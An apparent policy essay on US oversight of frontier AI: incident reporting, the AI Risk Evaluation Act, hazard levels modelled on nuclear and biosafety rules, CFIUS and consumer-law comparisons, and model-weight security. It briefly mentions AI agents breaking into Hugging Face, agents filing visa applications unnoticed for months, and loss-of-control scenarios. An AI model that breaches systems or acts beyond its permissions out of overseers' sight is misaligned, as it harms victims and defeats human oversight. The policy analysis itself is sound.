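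The reporting duty should not cover ordinary software bugs. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview alone has found thousands, and a government office that received all of them would have trouble spotting the one that mattered. Developers should report each bug to the company that can patch it.

If a discovery qualifies, the developer could send a short notice within a few days to explain what is affected and how sure its researchers are. Some notices would turn out to be mistaken and take up a little of officials' time. The quarterly summaries under California's SB 53 would be too slow. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes a formal notice to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and others. A qualifying discovery calls for a formal notice at once and wider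 sharing when defenders are ready to use the information.

The notice should also say which model made the discovery, how much computing the model used, and whether any released model can repeat it. Officials could then estimate how long they have before others catch up, although the lag UK AISI measured for open-weight models in hacking may not be the same in mathematics. The first notice should leave out the full method, because anyone who stole it from the government could use it.

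Choosing who receives the notice is harder. The NSA has the expertise, but it also collects foreign intelligence and may prefer to keep a useful weakness secret. In December it warned the public, but the rule shouldn't depend on it always doing so. CISA and NIST should also receive the notice, because their job is to help organizations defend themselves.

To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic apparently reported their discoveries without a specific duty to do so. But this is little evidence that other companies would do the same, since one might keep a weakness secret or publish it for the prestige. The two companies also refuse to publish exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported them. If reporting were required, officials would at least have the dates.

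The stronger worry is that developers would stop testing their models on encryption so they would have nothing to report. OpenAI and Anthropic cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The duty should therefore require developers to notify the government, not ask its permission, and developers shouldn't face penalties for what their models find. Regulators could also require these tests for the most capable models, so that developers couldn't avoid the duty by skipping them.

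## Congress: a Pentagon forecasting committee and hazard levels set by law

Congress has ordered the Defense Department to forecast advanced AI for its own planning, but it hasn't required frontier developers to let the government test their models. A 2025 Senate bill would impose that requirement. An unsigned framework from November 2026 would go further and sort models into hazard levels, much as the government sorts nuclear facilities.

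### The Pentagon's forecasting committee

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

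Lawfare describes the committee's members as senior defense officials. They have to forecast how AI will develop, assess where adversaries are heading, and plan for advanced systems such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the committee has kept to its schedule, it had met two or three times by December 2026. The January report may be the first good evidence of what it has done.

The law doesn't define AGI. Lawfare says people commonly use the term for AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking. If one official uses that definition and another means a system that can do AI research, their forecasts could be years apart without either being wrong. The committee should therefore define AGI before it gives a date.

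Forecasting for military planning differs from reviewing a company. Suppose the committee puts the chance that OpenAI builds its automated researcher by March 2028 at 20%. That could be enough to justify military preparations, which would be needed whether the system came from OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory. An evaluator needs to know whether OpenAI's evidence supports its date and whether its safeguards will be ready in time. The committee can use published research and intelligence about adversaries, but an evaluator needs the company's records, and section 1535 places duties mainly on the government rather than on companies.

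The Pentagon is also a customer. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the same law, many of them meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Section 1533 requires an assessment of major AI systems by 2028, but it covers the department's own systems (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*).

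The committee's forecasts could still help evaluators decide what to test. If the committee expected agents to run whole cyber operations by 2028, CAISI could start building a test for that. The report is due about 14 months before OpenAI's target date, which would leave time to build the test.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. The department is a plausible choice to run the program because its national laboratories already do classified weapons work.

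The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department's abandoned proposal used the same figure, but the bill makes the threshold harder to avoid by splitting up training. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it. If a developer produced a dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations, officials could do nothing under the bill until Congress changed the definition.

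A developer's duties would begin when it took steps to start a training run, which is much earlier than the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. The developer would have to hand over, on request, its code, training data, model weights and details of its training methods. The bill doesn't mention plans or forecasts, but its list only gives examples, so the department could probably ask for a training schedule too.

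The bill also explicitly covers the automation of AI research. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that analyzes "automated AI development capabilities", and update it every year. It would also have to help Congress judge whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines this as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. If such a system seemed likely, the department would propose responses, which could include nationalization. Congress could then compare what the companies say with a forecast based on the government's own tests.

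The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is also too broad. The program is supposed to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any such scenario. The definition covers any behavior contrary to a system's instructions, and only the last of its seven items mentions harm. Read literally, it would make a chatbot's writing 120 words when asked for 100 an adverse incident. Nearly every model would have a likelihood close to 100%, so the estimates wouldn't help Congress find the dangerous ones. The definition of a control incident that three agencies published in October avoids this problem by requiring "significant" actions.

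#### What happens after a bad result

A developer that refused to take part, or deployed a system without taking part, would be fined at least $1 million a day. For a large company, this minimum is less severe than it looks. If a company had annual revenue of $30 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $900 million, and the American minimum would take almost two and a half years to reach that sum. But the bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be much higher.

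A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the department reported terrible results. The department might be able to delay a release by asking for more material, since a developer that hadn't answered would be breaking the law, but that is a poor substitute for the power to block dangerous models. The bill also doesn't restrict internal deployment, because it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Officials could still examine a model used only internally, unless the developer persuaded a court that the model wasn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

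Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The description is fair, since the bill sets a heavy penalty for withholding required information. The prediction is less certain, because the department would need further legislation to set safety standards. The blog also notes that the bill provides no new funding, so the laboratories would have to take people and money from other work.

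#### The bill's prospects

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action as of June 2026. Unless it passes first, the bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. If the next Congress passed an identical bill on February 1, 2027, the testing program would be due by May 2 and the first oversight plan by January 27, 2028, just over a month before OpenAI's target month.

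The next Congress will probably be more receptive. After the November elections, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, published principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 if every senator votes. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that some Republicans may help, but that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

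Newer proposals fill some of the gaps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give the federal government this power and override state AI laws. The House's FRONTIER Act also starts at 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post. It places extra duties, including an annual independent audit, on developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The spending test is a useful addition because it can capture experiments that a training-compute threshold misses.

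### The November 2026 framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a short policy proposal with no named author. It is not a bill, and Congress would have to enact it before the government could impose most of it on unwilling companies.

The new framework's main idea is a common scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards at each level. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale and publish it within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. An earlier bipartisan Senate framework, described in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from Senator Jack Reed's office, covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, so loss of control is the notable addition. The new framework doesn't mention AI research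 automation, although the agencies could include it under loss of control.

One complaint in the framework is that a handful of developers now write their own standards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* supports this, since it lists separate policies from 12 companies. The policies share a basic structure of capability thresholds and matching safeguards, which would give the agencies a starting point. The agencies would still have to decide whether OpenAI's "Critical" level and another company's top tier mean the same thing.

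Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would check safeguards during a model's development, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do in their industries. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. METR's stay at Anthropic showed how much an inside team can learn, but METR was there by invitation.

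The examiners would look only at national security and stay out of "business decisions". This limit is meant to reassure companies, but it could keep examiners away from some of the best evidence about a developer's trajectory. Developers make business decisions when they choose how much computing capacity to buy and whether to build an automated researcher. The law should let examiners read the records of such decisions but not overrule the decisions themselves.

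The last part of the framework covers AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and serious incidents. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk or misrepresented its system's capabilities could face civil liability. A Pentagon contractor might therefore be liable for exaggerating what a current model can do.

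### Testing the nuclear analogy

The Energy Department assigns a nuclear facility to a hazard category mainly by how much radioactive material it contains. Each substance has a threshold quantity. If a facility has several substances, it reaches the category when the fractions add up to at least one:

(amount of A ÷ threshold for A) + (amount of B ÷ threshold for B) ≥ 1

A building with 50% of the threshold for one substance and 60% for another scores 1.1, so it is in the category. Two inspectors with the same inventory should get the same answer. Officials can also consider the material's form and how easily it would spread.

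A model's ability to hack can't be measured as directly as a weight, because its score depends on the tools it has, the computing budget for each attempt and how well the evaluators use it. Its danger in practice also depends on its safeguards and users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, had different safeguards and users despite sharing an underlying model. A model can also become more dangerous after its initial training. OpenAI has to revise its risk reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

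Nuclear regulators have already dealt with one of these problems. They categorize a facility by what could happen if its safety systems failed, then decide which safety systems it needs. Evaluators could do the same by rating a model with its safeguards off, then deciding which safeguards it needs.

Biosafety levels are a closer match for the rest. The four levels describe laboratory precautions, and scientists choose one based on both the organism and what they plan to do with it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, laboratories could do routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. Similarly, a model might need stricter safeguards when it can run for days with internet access than when it only answers questions.

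| | Nuclear category | Biosafety level | AI hazard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis | Amount and form of material | The organism and the planned work | Test results with specified tools and budget |
| How a second team checks it | Measures the material | Reviews the risk assessment | Repeats the tests, possibly with a different result |
| What could change it | Moving material in or out | A new procedure or new evidence about the organism | Further training, new tools or a larger budget |

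The biosafety comparison also weakens the framework's claim that America doesn't let companies decide how to handle deadly pathogens. Biosafety levels come from federal guidance that doesn't bind every private laboratory, although separate laws strictly control a list of the most dangerous organisms.

### Can tests and incidents replace a measured quantity?

The proposers would probably answer that a hazard scale can work without a measure as simple as grams of plutonium. Officials could define each level by what a model can do, then choose tests for that ability. For hacking, a level might require a model to solve a cyber range like UK AISI's Zero Energy in at least half of its attempts, with a fixed budget and its safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra would have met that standard, but GPT-5.6 Sol would not have.

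The framework also says officials should test the levels against real incidents. For example, they could check what level the draft scale would have given the agents that broke into Hugging Face before they did so. If it would have rated them low for loss of control, the scale would need changing. This is a good check, but a lack of known incidents wouldn't confirm a low rating. The model may be safe, or its developer may have failed to notice incidents, as happened for months with Anthropic's visa applications.

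Officials would also need a rule for unclear results, like those that led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra before settling the model's rating. A law could require similar caution. Until better evidence is available, a model would be placed at the highest level that tests can't rule out. Developers would then have a reason to help evaluators finish quickly.

The tests would need frequent replacement because AI capabilities, unlike the hazards of plutonium, change quickly. If hacking time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, they will be about 2.4 times as long by the end of the six months officials have to write the scale. Congress should therefore put the definitions of the levels in a published rule and let the agencies change the tests without a new law. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites a precedent in export controls, where the government published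 limits such as the length of encryption keys but kept its assessment methods classified.

With these changes, the analogy justifies matching safeguards to hazards, but it doesn't justify trusting an AI hazard level as much as people trust a nuclear category. An AI hazard level should come with the date of the tests, the tools and budget the model had, and a list of changes that would require a new rating.

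### The objection about foreign rivals

The strongest political objection is that mandatory review would slow American developers while foreign rivals continued. CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems* reports that the White House has warned that overregulation could hurt American competitiveness with China. Hawley replied that national security shouldn't "take a back seat to AI". That reply doesn't answer much of the objection, because the White House considers staying ahead of China a matter of national security.

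How much a review slows a developer depends on whether work continues during it. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months and each review takes three. If the company can build the next generation during the review, it still produces four generations in two years, with each release three months later. If it has to stop, it produces fewer than three. Embedded examiners make it easier for work to continue because they can start before the model is finished. The Risk Evaluation Act doesn't impose a waiting period.

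Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. This could slow development considerably. At the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, a generation takes four weeks, compared with about 20 in 2024. Adding the wait to each generation would stretch it to between 12.6 and 16.9 weeks, reducing a fivefold speed-up to between 1.2 and 1.6 times the 2024 pace. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, but the proposal is meant to slow development. Amodei also says authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he evidently thinks it is possible to slow down without letting that happen.

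CAISI's finding that DeepSeek was about eight months behind suggests there is some room for delay. If every American developer fell three months behind schedule once, the lead would shrink to about five months. A similar delay for every generation of models could eventually use up the lead unless China agreed to slow down too.

Review could also protect the lead, because the framework's examiners would check whether developers can keep their models from being stolen. A rival that stole a model's weights could match that model almost at once, at far less cost than training its own. Security checks are therefore the easiest part of mandatory review to defend to someone whose main worry is China, and Congress could require them even if it couldn't agree on when to block a release.

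## National-security review compared with consumer product safety law

Governments already inspect goods and take dangerous ones off the market, so it is reasonable to ask why frontier AI needs a separate review. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that proponents of comprehensive AI regulation confuse the use of AI systems within a country with the development of more capable systems at the frontier. The distinction is useful, but a single model can raise both kinds of problem, so an evaluator has to work out which risks belong to product regulators and which to national-security officials.

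### What the Consumer Product Safety Act covers

The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) created the Consumer Product Safety Commission to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury". The Commission's authority depends largely on the definition of a consumer product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018). The Act defines a consumer product as any article, or part of one, that a company makes or distributes for consumers to buy or use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. It excludes cars, medicines, food and aircraft, among other products.

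The definition doesn't mention software. A heater is plainly an article, so the Commission could act if a bug in its control program made it overheat. It is much less clear that a program people use over the internet is an article, since the word normally means a physical object. The product must also pose a risk of injury, which the Act defines as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. This excludes financial loss.

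The Act doesn't define "unreasonable", but the findings the Commission must make before issuing a safety rule show roughly what it means. The Commission must consider how serious the risk is, how many products the rule would affect, and how much the public needs them. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

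Suppose a type of heater injures 200 people a year, and a $5 part would prevent 150 of those injuries. If companies sell two million heaters a year, a rule requiring the part would cost $10 million a year, or about $67,000 for each injury prevented. People can disagree about whether the rule is worthwhile, but most of the numbers come from hospital records and a price list.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies would probably follow it. The Commission must also monitor whether companies comply. Outsiders can't tell whether most companies would follow the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI, because officials don't publish who takes part.

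A rule can take up to 20 months to come into effect on the Act's standard timetable. The Commission has up to 12 months to turn its first notice into a proposal and two more to issue the final rule, which can take effect up to six months later. At UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 19-fold in that time.

The Act has faster procedures for emergencies. The Commission can ask a court to seize a product that presents an imminent risk of death or severe injury, and it doesn't have to compare costs and benefits first. A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must also "immediately inform" the Commission when it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a dangerous defect. A law on AI control incidents could use the same test, so that reports wouldn't have to wait for a full investigation.

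If the Commission finds a substantial hazard after a hearing, it can order a company to stop selling the product, warn the public, and either repair the product, replace it or refund the price. The company has to submit a plan for doing this and can't charge customers for the remedy.

### How CFIUS judges a risk

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national-security risks. Its authority comes from the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department also used for its abandoned proposal on AI training plans.

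CFIUS divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat depends on the foreign investor's intent and capability to harm national security. Vulnerability is how far the nature of the American business exposes the country to such harm. Consequence is what could reasonably result if the investor exploited that vulnerability.

A faulty heater is equally dangerous whoever owns the factory, but the national-security risk of an acquisition depends partly on the buyer. Suppose a pension fund from an allied country and a company controlled by a rival's military both want to buy the same maker of chip-design software. The vulnerability and potential consequences are similar in both cases, but the threat differs, so CFIUS might approve the pension fund's purchase and oppose the other.

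The Committee needs credible evidence of the risk and must determine that other laws, apart from one on emergency economic powers, don't give the government adequate authority to deal with it. It would be sensible for AI evaluators to adopt the second condition, because it would stop a small office from repeating the work of banking or consumer regulators.

When CFIUS imposes conditions on a deal, officials must be able to verify that the company is following them. A sample list from CFIUS includes source-code reviews, limits on access to data and systems, and outside audits. All of these would make sense at a frontier developer. But CFIUS can't review an American developer's model without a foreign investment, so AI evaluators who adopt its method can't rely on its legal powers.

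### How the two differ

| | Consumer Product Safety Act | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | The public, especially people who use the product | The country as a whole |
| What triggers action | A defect, a broken safety rule or an unreasonable risk of injury | A foreign investment that may harm national security |
| Evidence | Injury records, tests and cost estimates | Credible evidence of a threat, which may include secret intelligence |
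| Adversary | Usually none | Central to the risk |
| Secrecy | A public database of reports, without trade secrets | Companies' filings are confidential, and some evidence is classified |
| Remedy | Warning, recall, repair, replacement or refund | Conditions on the deal, or a presidential order to block it |
| Appeal | A federal appeals court can overturn a safety rule | Courts can't review the President's findings but can hear complaints about unfair procedure |

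The most important difference is that national-security review deals with adversaries, who can switch targets. If half the owners of a faulty heater model get theirs repaired, injuries should fall by about half. But if a hacking group can attack 20 hospitals a year and 1,000 hospitals have the same weakness, fixing it in half of them may not reduce the number of victims at all, because the group can attack 20 of the other 500.

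Past records are also less informative when there is an adversary. Five years without a fire is good evidence that a heater is safe, but a power company may have gone that long without an AI-assisted attack only because attackers lacked a good enough model. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a safeguard's benefit the way the Commission does, and has to act on weaker evidence.

A court can uphold a consumer product safety rule only if "substantial evidence" on the record supports the Consumer Product Safety Commission's main findings. The President, by contrast, can block a foreign investment on "credible evidence" that it threatens to impair national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

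Officials who act on weaker, partly secret evidence will probably make more mistakes, so companies need a fair chance to reply. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* that a company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. A similar right would have helped Anthropic in the dispute over Fable 5.

Secrecy is also easier to justify when there is an adversary, but only for a time. The Commission publishes reports of harm from products in a database, normally within about three weeks of receiving them. This helps owners and doesn't make the products more dangerous. If officials published a working jailbreak, attackers could use it until the developer fixed the vulnerability. After the fix, most of the reason for secrecy would disappear, so an evaluator could set a date for publishing each finding and withhold it past that date only for a new reason.

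### One agent under both tests

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays bills and manages bank accounts for two million households, and a bug makes it send some users' savings to strangers. This product is dangerous in the everyday sense, and the company should stop the agent, fix the bug and return the money.

The Consumer Product Safety Act wouldn't apply, however, because nobody has been physically injured. Banking rules and the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair business practices would fit better. If the company sold the agent inside a device that controlled a gas oven, and the bug left the gas on, the Consumer Product Safety Commission would have a much stronger case. Either way, a national-security evaluator could normally leave the bug to other regulators.

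The same agent is also very good at finding flaws in other companies' software. It works as its maker intended, it harms no customers, and some customers may be delighted with this ability, so a product regulator would find no defect to justify a recall.

The result is different under CFIUS's three-part analysis of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is that a foreign intelligence service may want to disrupt American power companies and have the staff to use the agent to do it. The companies are vulnerable if they run old software and the agent's safeguards are easy to get around. The consequence could be a blackout. The risk would fall if the power companies fixed their software first, even though the agent would be just as good at hacking. The early release to trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 serves this purpose.

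If hackers copy the agent's weights, the households notice nothing, because the agent still pays their bills. The developer can repair its own copy for every customer within hours, far faster than a heater recall. But it can't repair or recall the stolen copy, which the thieves can run without safeguards, and refunding two million subscriptions wouldn't stop them.

Only prevention works against the theft of model weights, so an evaluator has to check a developer's security before a theft happens. The weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces a capable model, so a review tied to a planned release could come too late.

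### How secure the leading developers are

Model weights are an attractive target because they contain the results of a developer's large investments in data, algorithms and computing, according to the research organization RAND. Its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. A developer at level 5 could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers, according to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

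On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify them, according to Daily Sabah.

Other evidence makes the report fairly credible. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither is fully at level 3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in its August Risk Report that it couldn't stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Companies rarely exaggerate such weaknesses, since customers and investors dislike them. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that the company called model security one of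 its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection.

If the ratings are right, both companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined effort by China. Anthropic planned to have much stronger security by the time it crossed its research-speed threshold. If it has already crossed that threshold, as it reportedly told investors, it did so before that security was in place. An evaluator who reviews a developer's capability plan should therefore also ask for a dated security plan, and check whether the security will be ready by the time the developer expects to reach each capability.

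Developers have a commercial reason to delay better security. Rosen says it would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more. Inspectors could check developers against the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which is also meant to keep researchers productive.

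A rival could steal the knowledge of how to build a better model as well as the weights, and the knowledge is harder to guard. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and a spy could learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND lists 44 ways to steal it and proposes a separate set of five security levels. A secret method might never appear in any product, so a product regulator would have no reason to ask how well the developer protects it.

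### Where the contrast weakens

Other product laws cover much more than the American consumer law. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly through the market, but it also has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats as a rough counterpart to the American term "frontier models". The Act's Code of Practice covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and calls for forecasts from developers. So a legislature can use product law against dangers of this size if it defines harm broadly enough.

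The EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states and doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The AI Office can test whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, but national intelligence services are more likely to know who is planning such an attack. In CFIUS's terms, the office can study vulnerabilities and consequences but may know little about the threat. It would need information from those services to judge which abilities are most urgent.

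Product regulators can also act before anyone gets hurt. Companies can't sell a new medicine or airliner in the United States until a federal agency has approved it. Even the Consumer Product Safety Act requires outside laboratories to test many children's products before sale and again after a material change in design or manufacturing. AI evaluators could use a similar rule to catch changes like the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can also withdraw a laboratory's accreditation if a manufacturer has put undue influence on it. A similar safeguard would be useful for AI reviewers who depend on developers for access.

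Approval before sale is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a medicine. A medicine can be tested at a given dose against a particular disease, but an agent may have millions of uses that its maker hasn't thought of. Evaluators may also have to keep a model's test results from adversaries. Drug regulators don't have this problem, even though bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic after its approval.

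American officials also use the language of product law. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk reports that he rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer. The government's demand that Anthropic help repair the damage from its agents' visa applications resembles a consumer regulator's order to repair a product.

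This approach works well when an agent has harmed an identifiable victim, but less well before any harm has occurred or when a foreign government has stolen the model. Anthropic's test agents also weren't for sale. The reporting duty in the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to products that companies distribute in commerce, so it wouldn't cover a purely internal model even if software counted as an article.

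Scale can also turn a consumer problem into a national-security one. If the bug in the household agent empties a few accounts at random, banks and consumer regulators can handle it. But a foreign government that could trigger the same bug at will could take $3,000 from each of two million households on the first day of a war, $6 billion in all. An evaluator should therefore find out whether an attacker could control the bug before leaving it to consumer regulators.

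### Regulating the company instead of the model

Frontier AI may be better compared to banking than to medicines. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking.

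The proposal's example is a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Under this wording, a developer that budgeted $1.2 billion for 2027 would come under the law that January, perhaps before it had started its largest training run. A developer's own plans could therefore trigger review, which is unusual among the American schemes.

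Inspecting the whole company would help with several risks that rules about individual models don't cover, because an inspector could ask about them directly. A developer might fail to protect a secret method or to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge.

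Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a problem for rules based on training compute when AI automates research. Suppose a developer uses a model above the legal threshold to discover a better design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. It is hard to say whether the law should cover the new model, especially if human researchers contributed to the discovery. A law that covered the company would avoid this question, and the developer could report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using.

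Their approach also gives developers less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because a company's spending already brings it under regulation.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, however, argues that within a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with ability and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that even counting compute raises awkward questions, such as whether to include failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. They are right, but spending is hard to count too. A company like Google would have to decide how much of a shared data center's cost belongs to AI research, and might have a reason to choose a low figure.

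Developers could also try to evade the rule by splitting their spending among several companies. According to the paper, banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such an attempt would be obvious.

A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may become cheap to develop. If a company could build a model that helped people make biological weapons for $100 million, the $1 billion threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. The spending test would work best for a national-security evaluator alongside a test of ability, so that a small developer with an unusually dangerous model would still face review.

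The paper also discusses a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law. It would be less flexible than a spending test, but Congress might find it easier to adopt because several bills and laws already use that figure.

Company-level rules also need someone to enforce them. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organization, under consideration by the executive branch, that would set legally binding rules for every frontier developer. Companies could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court, which would give them clearer rights than they have under CFIUS. Critics worry that the industry would capture the organization or that it would stifle development. It could probably write good rules on audits and incident reports, since developers know the work. But it would be poorly suited to judging secret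 intelligence about a foreign attack on one developer, because that developer's competitors would also be members.
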